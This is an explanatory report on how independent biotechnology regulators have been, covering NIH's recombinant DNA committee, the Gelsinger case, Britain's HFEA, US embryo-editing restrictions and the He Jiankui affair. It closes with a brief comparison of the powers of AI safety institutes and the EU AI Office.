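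Fredrickson's account strongly supports Aidinoff and Kaiser. He wrote that by spring 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing influence over scientists, and critics in several communities were threatening to regulate or ban the work. Scientists supplied most of the technical rules, but they had a strong reason to accept them because the alternative might be a local ban.

The guidelines soon became less strict. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also took over appointing the committee's members from NIH's director and added more people from outside science. This made the committee more independent of the research programme just as it began to regulate less. By about 1982 few of the original controls remained.

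NIH's decision to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research looks justified. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, scientists produced no new epidemic organism by accident in three decades of this research. Careful containment could have explained the lack of such accidents at first, but there were still none after NIH relaxed the rules. Walters estimates that the early caution delayed research by two or three years at most, and considers that delay reasonable because nobody knew the risks at the time.

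In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to make the NIH guidelines voluntary and abolish the advisory committee. NIH director Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules but kept the committee. A funder can evidently refuse prominent researchers' requests, at least when its director expects the public to object.

### Two agencies for gene therapy

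In the mid-1980s the committee took responsibility for reviewing experiments that put genes into patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, claimed authority over the same experiments. The committee discussed proposals in public, while the FDA reviewed them in private because companies' applications contained commercial secrets. The FDA had legal power over all such trials, including those with only private funding.

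NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee in 1996, but scientific societies and others objected. The next year NIH kept the committee as an adviser and left the power to approve trials to the FDA. In *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), an NIH working group concluded that this change had probably made people less willing to serve on the committee and given researchers the impression that its advice was unimportant. Researchers could also enrol patients before the committee had discussed a trial.

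### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a disabled virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial tested safety, so the researchers did not expect it to help him. On September 13 they gave him the highest dose in the study. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later, the first person whose death doctors directly attributed to gene therapy.

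James Wilson directed the institute that ran the Gelsinger trial and had founded Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008) reports that Wilson and his family held 30 percent of Genovo's shares and the university 3.2 percent. Genovo paid the institute more than $4 million a year. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson received stock worth about $13.5 million and the university about $1.4 million.

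The university had examined the conflict in 1995, although it could itself profit from Wilson's arrangement with Genovo. Members of its conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research that might make him money. The draft minutes of one meeting also included a question about how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left it out. The committee let Wilson keep his shares, without voting rights, and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board.

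It is hard to show that money changed any particular decision. The university said Wilson had no part in recruiting or treating patients, although he had helped design the trial and was its sponsor. Patients signed a consent form that mentioned the financial interests in one sentence without giving their size, which was still more than most consent forms disclosed at the time.

NIH's advisory committee had approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to one, with four abstentions. Some members objected to testing the treatment on people with mild disease and to putting the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to inject it into the general bloodstream instead. In 1997 the FDA asked them to go back to injecting it into the liver's blood supply, reasoning that the virus would travel to the liver anyway. Nobody told the advisory committee. Using the general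 bloodstream might not have saved Gelsinger, but the outside experts who had questioned the plan lost their chance to discuss it again.

### Missing reports and new rules

After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked gene-therapy researchers for their records and learned of 691 serious illnesses and deaths among volunteers over seven years. According to Distillations, researchers had promptly reported only 39 of them, or fewer than 6 percent. The Progress Educational Trust noted at the time that many patients had been terminally ill before they joined a trial, so it was unclear how many deaths the treatments had caused. But without prompt reports, other researchers and volunteers could not look for patterns in these cases.

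The division of work between the agencies made this worse. Researchers were supposed to report serious harm to both. NIH could make these reports public, but the FDA generally needed permission from the company or institution running the trial. Some researchers had asked NIH to keep their reports confidential, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death?*. The FDA, which had stronger powers, was therefore less open than NIH, which depended on researchers to tell it what had gone wrong.

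In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at Wilson's institute, which closed in 2002. In a 2005 settlement, the university paid the federal government $514,000 and Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his human research. The university also revised its rules on researchers' financial interests.

NIH's working group considered restoring the advisory committee's power to approve trials, but when pressed, the committee's members cared more about completing their review before any patient enrolled. In 2000, NIH changed its guidelines so that the committee reviewed trials before the local safety and ethics boards did. The FDA introduced a new plan for monitoring trials that year, and NIH opened a public database of gene-therapy trials in 2004, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). These reforms let the committee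 review trials earlier and with more information, but it still could not stop a trial.

### The end of the committee's reviews

In August 2018 NIH proposed to end the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials. NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, argued in *The Next Phase of Human Gene-Therapy Oversight* (2018) that gene therapy was no longer so unusual or unpredictable that it needed special oversight, and that NIH was duplicating the FDA's work. The FDA had more than 700 active applications for gene-therapy trials and had approved its first gene therapies in 2017.

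The change took effect in April 2019. NIH also stopped requiring researchers to send it safety reports from these trials. It renamed the committee and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies. The case against duplication was strong because the FDA had long had the expertise and legal power to judge trials, and funding the research it regulated was not its main job. But the FDA still had to protect companies' confidential information, whereas the committee's public reviews had let outsiders hear experts question a trial before anyone was harmed.

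## How do Britain and the United States control embryo editing?

In Britain, a scientist who wants to edit a human embryo needs a licence from a regulator that Parliament created for fertility treatment and embryo research. In the United States, a privately funded scientist needs no federal licence for the same experiment. Neither country lets anyone start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain forbids it in a permanent criminal law, while the US Congress blocks it with a budget clause that expires every year.

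### Britain's compromise

In 1978 an English woman gave birth to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which clinicians combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory. The British government later asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended letting licensed scientists keep embryos for research for up to 14 days. At about that point the first sign of the body's layout appears, a line of cells called the primitive streak, and after that an embryo rarely splits into twins. People who thought life began at fertilisation rejected the distinction between embryos before and after 14 days, but a limit in days is easy to check.

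In February 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval to a ban on embryo research by 238 votes to 66, but the bill ran out of time. The vote gave scientists a strong reason to accept regulation, as American scientists had when towns threatened to ban genetic engineering. The government later introduced its own bill with two versions of the main clause, one banning embryo research and one allowing it under licence. Most members could vote as they wished, and the Commons chose licensing by 364 to 193. A 1991 commentary in a text collection at IDS Mannheim, a language institute, called the law a model for "a workable compromise between incompatible ethical positions".

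### Who may run the regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which opened in 1991. Anyone who creates or keeps an embryo without a licence commits an offence, and no licence can allow an embryo to be kept past the 14-day limit, as RRM Academy's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* explains.

The Act's rules on membership, in *Schedule 1 The Authority*, limit the influence that the professions overseen by the HFEA have over it. The chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped decide to fund such research. People from these groups must fill at least a third of the other seats but fewer than half. The HFEA therefore has specialists who can recognise a bad application but cannot outvote the other members. Members must also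 declare any interest in a licence and normally cannot take part in the decision.

The Act gives much less protection from politicians. The health secretary appoints every member for a term of up to three years and can reappoint them, so a member who hopes for a second term has some reason not to annoy the minister. But the minister can dismiss members only for long absence or because they are unable or unfit to do the job.

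The HFEA says it is funded by licence fees, a fee on IVF treatments and a small government grant. Its income therefore grows with the industry, which treated about 6,000 IVF patients in 1991 and more than 52,000 in 2023. But a single clinic has little financial influence over the regulator, because if the clinic closed, most of its patients would probably pay the same fee elsewhere.

### Editing research and mitochondrial donation

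In February 2016 the HFEA licensed Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit donated embryos left over from IVF. Niakan wanted to know which genes an embryo needs in its first week. Her team disabled a gene called OCT4 and found that embryos without it usually failed to form a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the womb. The team later reported that editing had sometimes deleted or rearranged long stretches of DNA near the target, which is some of the evidence against using the method in pregnancies.

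The HFEA could not have licensed a pregnancy. Since Parliament amended the Act in 2008, anyone who places an embryo with altered DNA in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years. The amendment allowed for one exception, to prevent diseases of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy.

Mitochondria have a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in these genes can be fatal. In the technique that British doctors use, embryologists remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA, taken from their own fertilised egg. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor. The technique doesn't edit any genes, but the change is heritable because a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

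An expert panel reviewed the science for the HFEA four times between 2011 and 2016. Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. The HFEA waited until December 2016 to let clinics apply, and it decides each patient's case separately. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients. That month the only licensed clinic, in Newcastle, reported eight births to seven women, and none of the children had signs of mitochondrial disease.

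Eight young children are not enough evidence that the technique is safe over a lifetime. The process was also less open after the vote than before it. In 2023, the public learned of the first births only because *The Guardian* made a freedom-of-information request. But Parliament decided whether to allow the technique and the HFEA decided who could receive it, so the Newcastle doctors controlled neither decision.

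### The plan to abolish the HFEA

In 2010 a new coalition government proposed to abolish the HFEA to save money and reduce the number of public bodies. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, would have taken over most of its work. Most respondents to a 2012 consultation opposed the transfer. The commission had recently failed to act on a warning about abuse at a private hospital, which made it a doubtful choice for more responsibility. In January 2013 ministers decided to keep the HFEA and ordered a review of its efficiency.

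Scientists and fertility specialists were among the HFEA's defenders. Their support would be suspicious under Stigler's theory, since firms may defend a regulator that serves them. But researchers also had an honest reason to want a trusted regulator, because Parliament might have banned their work without one.

### Unproven treatments

The HFEA has less control over what clinics sell. Many offer "add-ons", extra treatments that are supposed to improve the chance of a baby. In July 2026 a health minister told the House of Lords that most add-ons did not have enough evidence of a benefit, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* (2026). The HFEA publishes information about add-ons but has little power to stop clinics selling them.

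The HFEA also cannot fine anyone. The regulator explains in *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, that it can suspend or remove a licence, but this may close a clinic and disrupt its patients' treatment. In the inspection model, the penalty F is very large on paper, but a clinic knows that the regulator will hesitate to impose it for misleading advertising. Online companies are even harder to control because they can arrange most of a patient's care without a licence, as long as a licensed clinic collects the eggs and transfers the embryos. One of the best known, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024.

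The HFEA's complaint about the law is convincing, even though a regulator that asks for more power has an interest in calling its existing powers inadequate. Patients now pay privately for 73 percent of treatment, mostly at commercial clinics, and Parliament has not changed how the HFEA regulates since 1990. However, the HFEA's own figures show safety incidents in fewer than 1 percent of more than 100,000 treatment, storage and donation cycles in 2024/25.

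The HFEA published its proposals in 2023. In January 2026 the government was still "continuing to engage" with it about them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026). The HFEA has also recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, which many researchers want. Parliament would have to agree, so the HFEA could not relax the limit alone, even if it sympathised too much with scientists.

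### American control through money

Since 1996 Congress has barred the US health department from funding research that creates human embryos for experiments, destroys them or exposes them to serious risk. The ban, which Congress renews every year, keeps NIH out of a field in which it might have set the rules. NIH could punish Martin Cline through his grants, but it can't do the same to a privately funded embryo researcher. Some states restrict embryo research and university ethics committees review much of it, but no federal body regulates it as the HFEA does in Britain.

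The FDA claims authority over edited embryos used to start a pregnancy, which it regards as medical products. A clause in its annual budget, first passed in December 2015, stops it from considering applications to use them. A company can normally begin a human trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. If the US Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing applications, a trial might have gone ahead by default. The bill before Congress for fiscal 2027 therefore provides that any application involving a heritable change to an embryo "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin.

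The clause leaves officials no discretion, so a company gains nothing by winning over an FDA reviewer. But it blocks mitochondrial donation and keeps the FDA from judging evidence that might one day justify a trial. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, defends the clause, telling Undark that it has "held a line" while people discuss whether a ban should be permanent (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

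### Can a yearly ban last?

By 2026 the clause had lasted more than ten years under presidents and congressional majorities of both parties. It came closest to being dropped in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of its draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Few politicians want to be known for allowing designer babies, and opponents of the clause have to make removing it a priority in negotiations over billions of dollars in government funding.

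Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might loosen the rules because it favours deregulation and IVF. But House Republicans have so far kept the clause in their 2027 bill, which the House passed, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* says the clause may even lead to tighter restrictions.

The clause has lasted only because Congress keeps renewing it. Parliament would have to pass a new law to end Britain's ban, but a few negotiators could end the American one by dropping a paragraph from a very long bill. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on December 7 that Congress had no deal to replace the temporary budget due to run out on December 11, 2026. Temporary budgets usually carry over the previous year's conditions, so another one would probably keep the clause in force.

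### The FDA and somatic editing

Without the clause, a company would still have to submit its trial to the FDA, which could block it as unsafe. The FDA's independence would then matter much more, and its decisions on somatic editing give some idea of how it might act. It approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy for sickle cell disease, in 2023. In 2025 it let doctors in Philadelphia treat a baby with an editing therapy designed for him alone. That November its leaders proposed a faster route to approval for such personalised therapies. A company could rely on results from a few patients if it knew the genetic cause of the disease and could show that the treatment had corrected it. A large trial is impossible when only one child has the mutation, but a trial with only a few patients may miss a rare side effect.

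Companies' fees provide nearly half of the FDA's money. A Senate plan for fiscal 2026 gave the agency $7 billion, including $3.4 billion from fees, according to Food Safety News' *Senate committee seeks to rein in some of President Trump's USDA, FDA* (2025). The FDA and the industry negotiate the fee programme, including review deadlines, every five years. Critics think this makes the agency treat companies as customers. Defenders reply that the fees pay for experts and that a company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides.

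The critics' best-known recent example is Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that adds a gene rather than editing one. In 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, widened its approval over his own reviewers' objections, although the therapy had missed the main goal of a large trial. Marks argued that other results showed a benefit for children with a fatal disease. Two teenagers who had received the therapy died of liver failure in 2025. The case shows that one senior official can overrule the people who know the data best, but it does not prove that Marks wanted to please the company.

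Contact with developers can also improve a regulator's knowledge. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of how US agencies keep up with gene therapy and self-driving vehicles, found that the agencies used meetings and other resources to build expertise both among their own staff and outside government.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several American companies announced or expanded plans for heritable editing in 2025. The table draws on Undark and on a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) of *Financial Times* reporting.

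| Company | Backers and money | Stated plans | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase | Find out whether editing can safely prevent serious disease | Active |
| Manhattan Genomics | Private investors | Prevent inherited disease; change the US restrictions | Closed after its founders disagreed about where to operate |
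| Bootstrap Bio | Private investors | Prevent disease, and eventually influence traits such as intelligence | Closed in late 2025 for lack of money |

Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. In its launch statement, the company said it would do only research, work only in the United States and offer mitochondrial donation if the law allowed it. By September it was testing its editing technology in cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Nucleus Genomics already sells embryo screening for $9,999. It is also paying for editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing to customers eventually. Its backers include Founders Fund, the investment firm of Peter Thiel, who has also invested in nuclear startups.

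Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because IVF clinics can usually test several embryos and choose one without the faulty gene. Testing doesn't help when every embryo will inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such cases would account for fewer than a dozen US births a year. A company that wants a large market may therefore have to edit embryos that parents could have screened, or sell enhancements. Preventive says it will not sacrifice safety for speed, but that promise is hard to judge before the company has customers.

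In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They thought the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade". Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, estimated three to five years. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a meeting in California that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

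The entrepreneur who gave the shortest estimate has an interest in the outcome, but so do the groups behind the moratorium. Their members develop somatic therapies that can cost $2 million or more, while the startups hope to edit an embryo for about $5,000. A scandal over edited babies could also damage somatic medicine. The science still supports caution, because a clinic can safely remove only a few of an embryo's cells to check an edit and so cannot be sure what the rest contain.

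The three groups cannot enforce their moratorium, but patent holders have slightly more control. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the newest editing tools, forbids companies to use them for heritable changes, though universities need no written licence for their own research.

People can also easily avoid national rules by going abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation. Zhang's team had created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. In 2017, the FDA told him to stop marketing the technique. Bootstrap Bio considered trials in Honduras before it closed, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates. Chase Denecke, Bootstrap's founder, expects the first customers to be parents who travel to countries with loose IVF rules.

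## What did the first gene-edited babies reveal about oversight?

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019. No other births from edited embryos have become public. Chinese rules already forbade such pregnancies, but hospitals' own ethics committees reviewed experiments, and He Jiankui got past them.

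### The experiment and its approval

He Jiankui used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The fathers were not expected to infect the children, because washing the sperm before IVF removes the virus. He therefore exposed the babies to the risks of editing to protect them from an infection they could avoid in other ways. According to his own data, editing changed both copies of the gene in only one twin, so the other would not have been protected.

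*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes an application for ethical approval, dated March 7, 2017, to Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. It had the signatures of seven members of the hospital's ethics committee. The committee's chair, Lin Zhitong, was an administrator at the hospital and a former director of Direct Genomics, He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company. After news of the babies broke, the hospital said the committee had never met to discuss the experiment and that it suspected the signatures were forged.

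He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. The city had reportedly given him $6 million to start work there, under a programme to attract researchers from abroad. The university said it had known nothing about the experiment, although he held the first consent meeting on its campus. The Scientist suggested in a headline that the government may have funded the trial, but official investigators said he had raised the money himself. In 2017 he also asked a consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company, and the next year he discussed opening a clinic in China with John Zhang, the New York doctor who had carried out mitochondrial donation in Mexico.

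### The scientists who knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford University, advised against the experiment and then told him to get the proper approvals. When Quake heard of the first pregnancy, he replied that it was "quite an achievement". Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, warned He that he was risking the child's health, but asked not to be "kept in the loop". Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent more than half an hour telling He why the plan was wrong and assumed he had persuaded him, but the trial was already under way.

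Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, attended the first consent meeting. Deem's lawyers denied that he had met the parents of the edited children. The news site STAT later reported that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which he also denies (Williams, *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*).

In the inspection model's terms, these colleagues had plenty of knowledge but little willingness to report it. According to *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019), those who later spoke publicly defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure what he intended. They also had no obvious place to take their concerns. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating one.

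### The official findings

In January 2019, investigators from Guangdong province reported preliminary findings that He Jiankui had used forged ethics documents. They said he had also arranged for other people to take the volunteers' blood tests, because China did not let people with HIV use assisted reproduction (Xinhua, *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies*, 2019). Two women became pregnant, one couple withdrew and the other five couples did not conceive. His university dismissed him.

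On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). They were convicted of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific offence of implanting an edited embryo.

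### Independence, law or deception?

If the signatures on the application were genuine, the committee approved a forbidden experiment while its chair had ties to the applicant's company, which would be a clear failure of independence from industry. If someone forged them, the committee never saw the application, so even an independent committee could not have refused it. The court accepted that the certificate was false, but the Guangdong investigators released no documents, so outsiders cannot check how much the hospital knew.

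Deception explains only part of the failure. The swapped blood tests might have fooled any clinic, but the application openly described a plan to edit embryos for pregnancy, and any competent reviewer who read it could have seen that the children did not need the treatment. The bigger weakness was that the experiment needed only a hospital certificate to go ahead. In Britain, a clinic would have needed a licence from the HFEA, which would know whether it had issued one.

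The law was also weak. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, point out that He Jiankui broke 2003 guidelines that carried no specific charge or sentence. A qualified doctor who did the same might have escaped the charge that sent him to prison. Zou and colleagues also report that members of hospital ethics committees often held several jobs at the same institution and had no relevant training. A tougher penalty might have deterred He Jiankui's colleagues, but it would not have made these committees more independent.

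### China's new rules

China has since added penalties at several levels.

| Rule | What it requires | Penalty | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code article, in force 2021 | Research on human genes and embryos must obey the law and respect health and ethics | Civil liability | Courts |
| Criminal Law amendment, in force 2021 | Nobody may implant an edited or cloned human embryo | Up to seven years in prison in the worst cases | Police, prosecutors and courts |
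| Ethics guidelines, 2024 | No clinical research on heritable editing for now | None of their own | A national ethics committee advises |
| State Council Order 818, in force 2026 | No clinical research on banned technologies | Large fines and bans from research | National and local health departments |

China's criminal offence of implanting edited embryos applies to doctors as well as to people without a medical licence, which closes the legal gap exposed by the He Jiankui case. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* overstates the law's reach, because laboratory research remains legal.

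The 2024 ethics guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible" at present. They would allow it to be considered only after scientists have solved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues find the tone more supportive of innovation than that of earlier policies. Center for Genetics and Society's *China's ethics guidelines* likewise describes them as a sign that the government is ready to give genome editing research more support.

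Order 818, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), is the most detailed of the new rules. It allows only top-grade hospitals to test new biomedical technologies on people. A hospital's academic and ethics committees must both approve a study. The hospital then has five working days to file it with the national health department, along with the committees' opinions and proof of funding. The department publishes a list of filed studies and has specialists evaluate them. It can suspend a risky study and must stop one that poses major risks.

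A clinic or volunteer can now check whether a study is on the national list, which would have made He Jiankui's certificate less useful. But filing a study does not license it. The hospital's own committees still make the first decision, and the order lets the hospital begin once they approve. A researcher who expects a refusal may also not file at all.

A hospital that made less than 1 million yuan from banned research would pay a fine of between 1 million and 10 million yuan. If it made more, it would pay 10 to 20 times its gains. The people responsible face bans of ten years to life from clinical research.

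### Regulators that also promote biotechnology

Under Order 818, the state "encourages and supports" clinical research on the same technologies that it regulates. The national health department both supervises the research and approves successful treatments for general use. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that some therapies can now reach the market this way without registration by the drug regulator. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and also set up the committee behind the ethics guidelines.

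The national health department's role resembles the dual mandate of the US Atomic Energy Commission, though the department has patients to protect as well as an industry to encourage. Local health departments may have a harder job because they carry out inspections for city and provincial governments that often compete for biotechnology companies. Shenzhen, for example, had paid to recruit He Jiankui.

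The central government does seem willing to restrict profitable treatments. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports draft rules meant to stop institutions from using loopholes to sell experimental treatments.

A recent death shows why review by hospitals remains a concern. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after experimental somatic gene editing for a condition that did not threaten her life. She was in a trial at a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiaotong University School of Medicine. According to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*, the hospital allowed the trial under a provision that required no approval from national regulators, and afterwards paid a modest fine to the local health authority. The lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, left her out of a paper in *Nature*. The public learned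 of her death in July 2026 from an investigation by *Science* and the news site Retraction Watch. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that the medical school was then investigating. By November Qiu had lost his job.

The trial took place before Order 818, which now requires hospitals to suspend a study after a severe reaction and report to the national health department. But the hospital's own ethics committee decides whether the study can resume. A hospital that fails to report is first ordered to do so, and if it ignores the order, it can be fined at most 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. The fine for concealing records can be ten times as high, but even that is small for a large hospital, so oversight depends heavily on whether staff or parents complain.

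### Summits, a commission and the WHO

Scientists had been trying to set an international norm since 2015, when a Chinese team announced it had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, the US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington. Its organisers supported laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed.

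In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". He Jiankui later told Alta Charo, a lawyer on the committee, that he had met all the criteria. His work did not meet them, because they required a serious medical need and no reasonable alternative, but nobody was responsible for checking his claim.

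The second summit opened in Hong Kong the day after the news of the twins broke. One of its organisers, Pei Duanqing, had learned of the edited embryos months earlier and strongly criticised the work, according to two of Cohen's sources. The organisers condemned the experiment but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. They asked for "attention to societal effects" instead of the broad agreement that the first summit had asked for.

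The academies then appointed an international commission, which published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in 2020. The commission recommended that no one attempt a pregnancy until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It said the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases, for couples with little or no chance of having a genetically related child without the disease. It also called for an international panel to assess the science and a way for people to report suspicious research.

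The World Health Organization (WHO) published its own governance framework in 2021, written by an 18-member committee. The framework was broader, covering somatic editing and fair access to treatments, and it recommended a registry of trials and a confidential way to report unethical research. The WHO cannot inspect a clinic or punish a scientist, so its proposals depend on governments for enforcement. In 2023 a third summit, in London, repeated that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

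### Who should ask the questions?

David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who helped organise Asilomar and co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, called the experiment "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". He blamed a lack of transparency, which implies that the norm was sound and that He Jiankui evaded it by working in secret. In 2019 Baltimore opposed a formal moratorium because he thought it would be hard to revise as the science changed. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British geneticist who questioned He Jiankui on stage in Hong Kong and led the London summit, also preferred regulation. But Paul Berg, Baltimore's fellow organiser at Asilomar, joined Eric Lander and others in calling for a moratorium.

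Charo reasonably doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, who had already ignored a Chinese prohibition. But a moratorium would have prevented him from claiming that he had met the experts' criteria, and might have made it easier for his confidants to recognise that they should report him.

In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha make the more basic criticism that Asilomar let scientists decide which questions counted, mostly ones about laboratory safety, and left the public to react to the answers. The same approach to embryo editing starts with how to edit safely, when people may first want to discuss whether parents should make such changes at all. Hurlbut, who also defends the US budget clause, told Cohen that scientific leaders "contributed to this" by failing to draw a clear enough line. Hurlbut and Jasanoff have proposed a "global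 observatory" to bring together people with different views.

Richard Hynes, another member of the 2017 committee, replied that it was "straining the facts" to say the report had licensed the experiment. He pointed out that the committee had wanted government regulation as well as self-regulation. Hynes is right about the report, but his reply does not answer the complaint about who chose its questions. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, an article on the politics of genome editing, also raises the possibility that elite scientists who help to write the rules may have interests of their own.

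Like a summit, an observatory would have no power to stop a secret experiment. The critics' case is stronger on the decision to permit heritable editing. Elected politicians could make that decision, as Britain's Parliament did for mitochondrial donation.

### What has the norm prevented?

A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that none allowed heritable editing and 70 had policies against it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get official approval. The scientific norm probably made it easier for governments to refuse such plans. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the law, the technical problems and the small number of couples who need the procedure.

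The norm has also become less absolute. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". South Africa's 2024 guidelines were more encouraging of such editing than those of other countries. In June 2026 some scientists feared that new laboratory research on single-cell embryos could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

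The lack of other known births is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. If each secret birth had a 50 percent chance of staying secret, the chance that three independent cases would all stay hidden would be 12.5 percent. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against many secret births, but only weak evidence against a single one.

The twins' case suggests that gene-editing experiments can stay secret. None of the roughly 60 people on Ferrell's list made this one public before a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found it in a Chinese trial registry. He Jiankui, who wanted the world to know what he had done, had posted a description there himself. But a clinic selling edited embryos to wealthy parents would have good reason to promise them privacy.

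## Are the public bodies that oversee AI independent of AI companies?

Most of the public bodies that oversee AI take no money from AI companies, so they are financially independent in a way that the NRC, the HFEA and the FDA are not. But the British and American testing institutes still depend on AI companies, because they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's regulator has strong legal powers, but it belongs to the European Commission, which also promotes AI, and politicians can redirect it as well as the two institutes.

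### Who can stop a release?

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan opened one the next February. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None had regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, also tests models, but it enforces a law, the AI Act.

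| Body | Where it sits | Can it compel information? | Can it fine? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | No | No | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, by demanding restriction or withdrawal |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Each EU state decides | Yes | Yes | Yes, for products that use AI |
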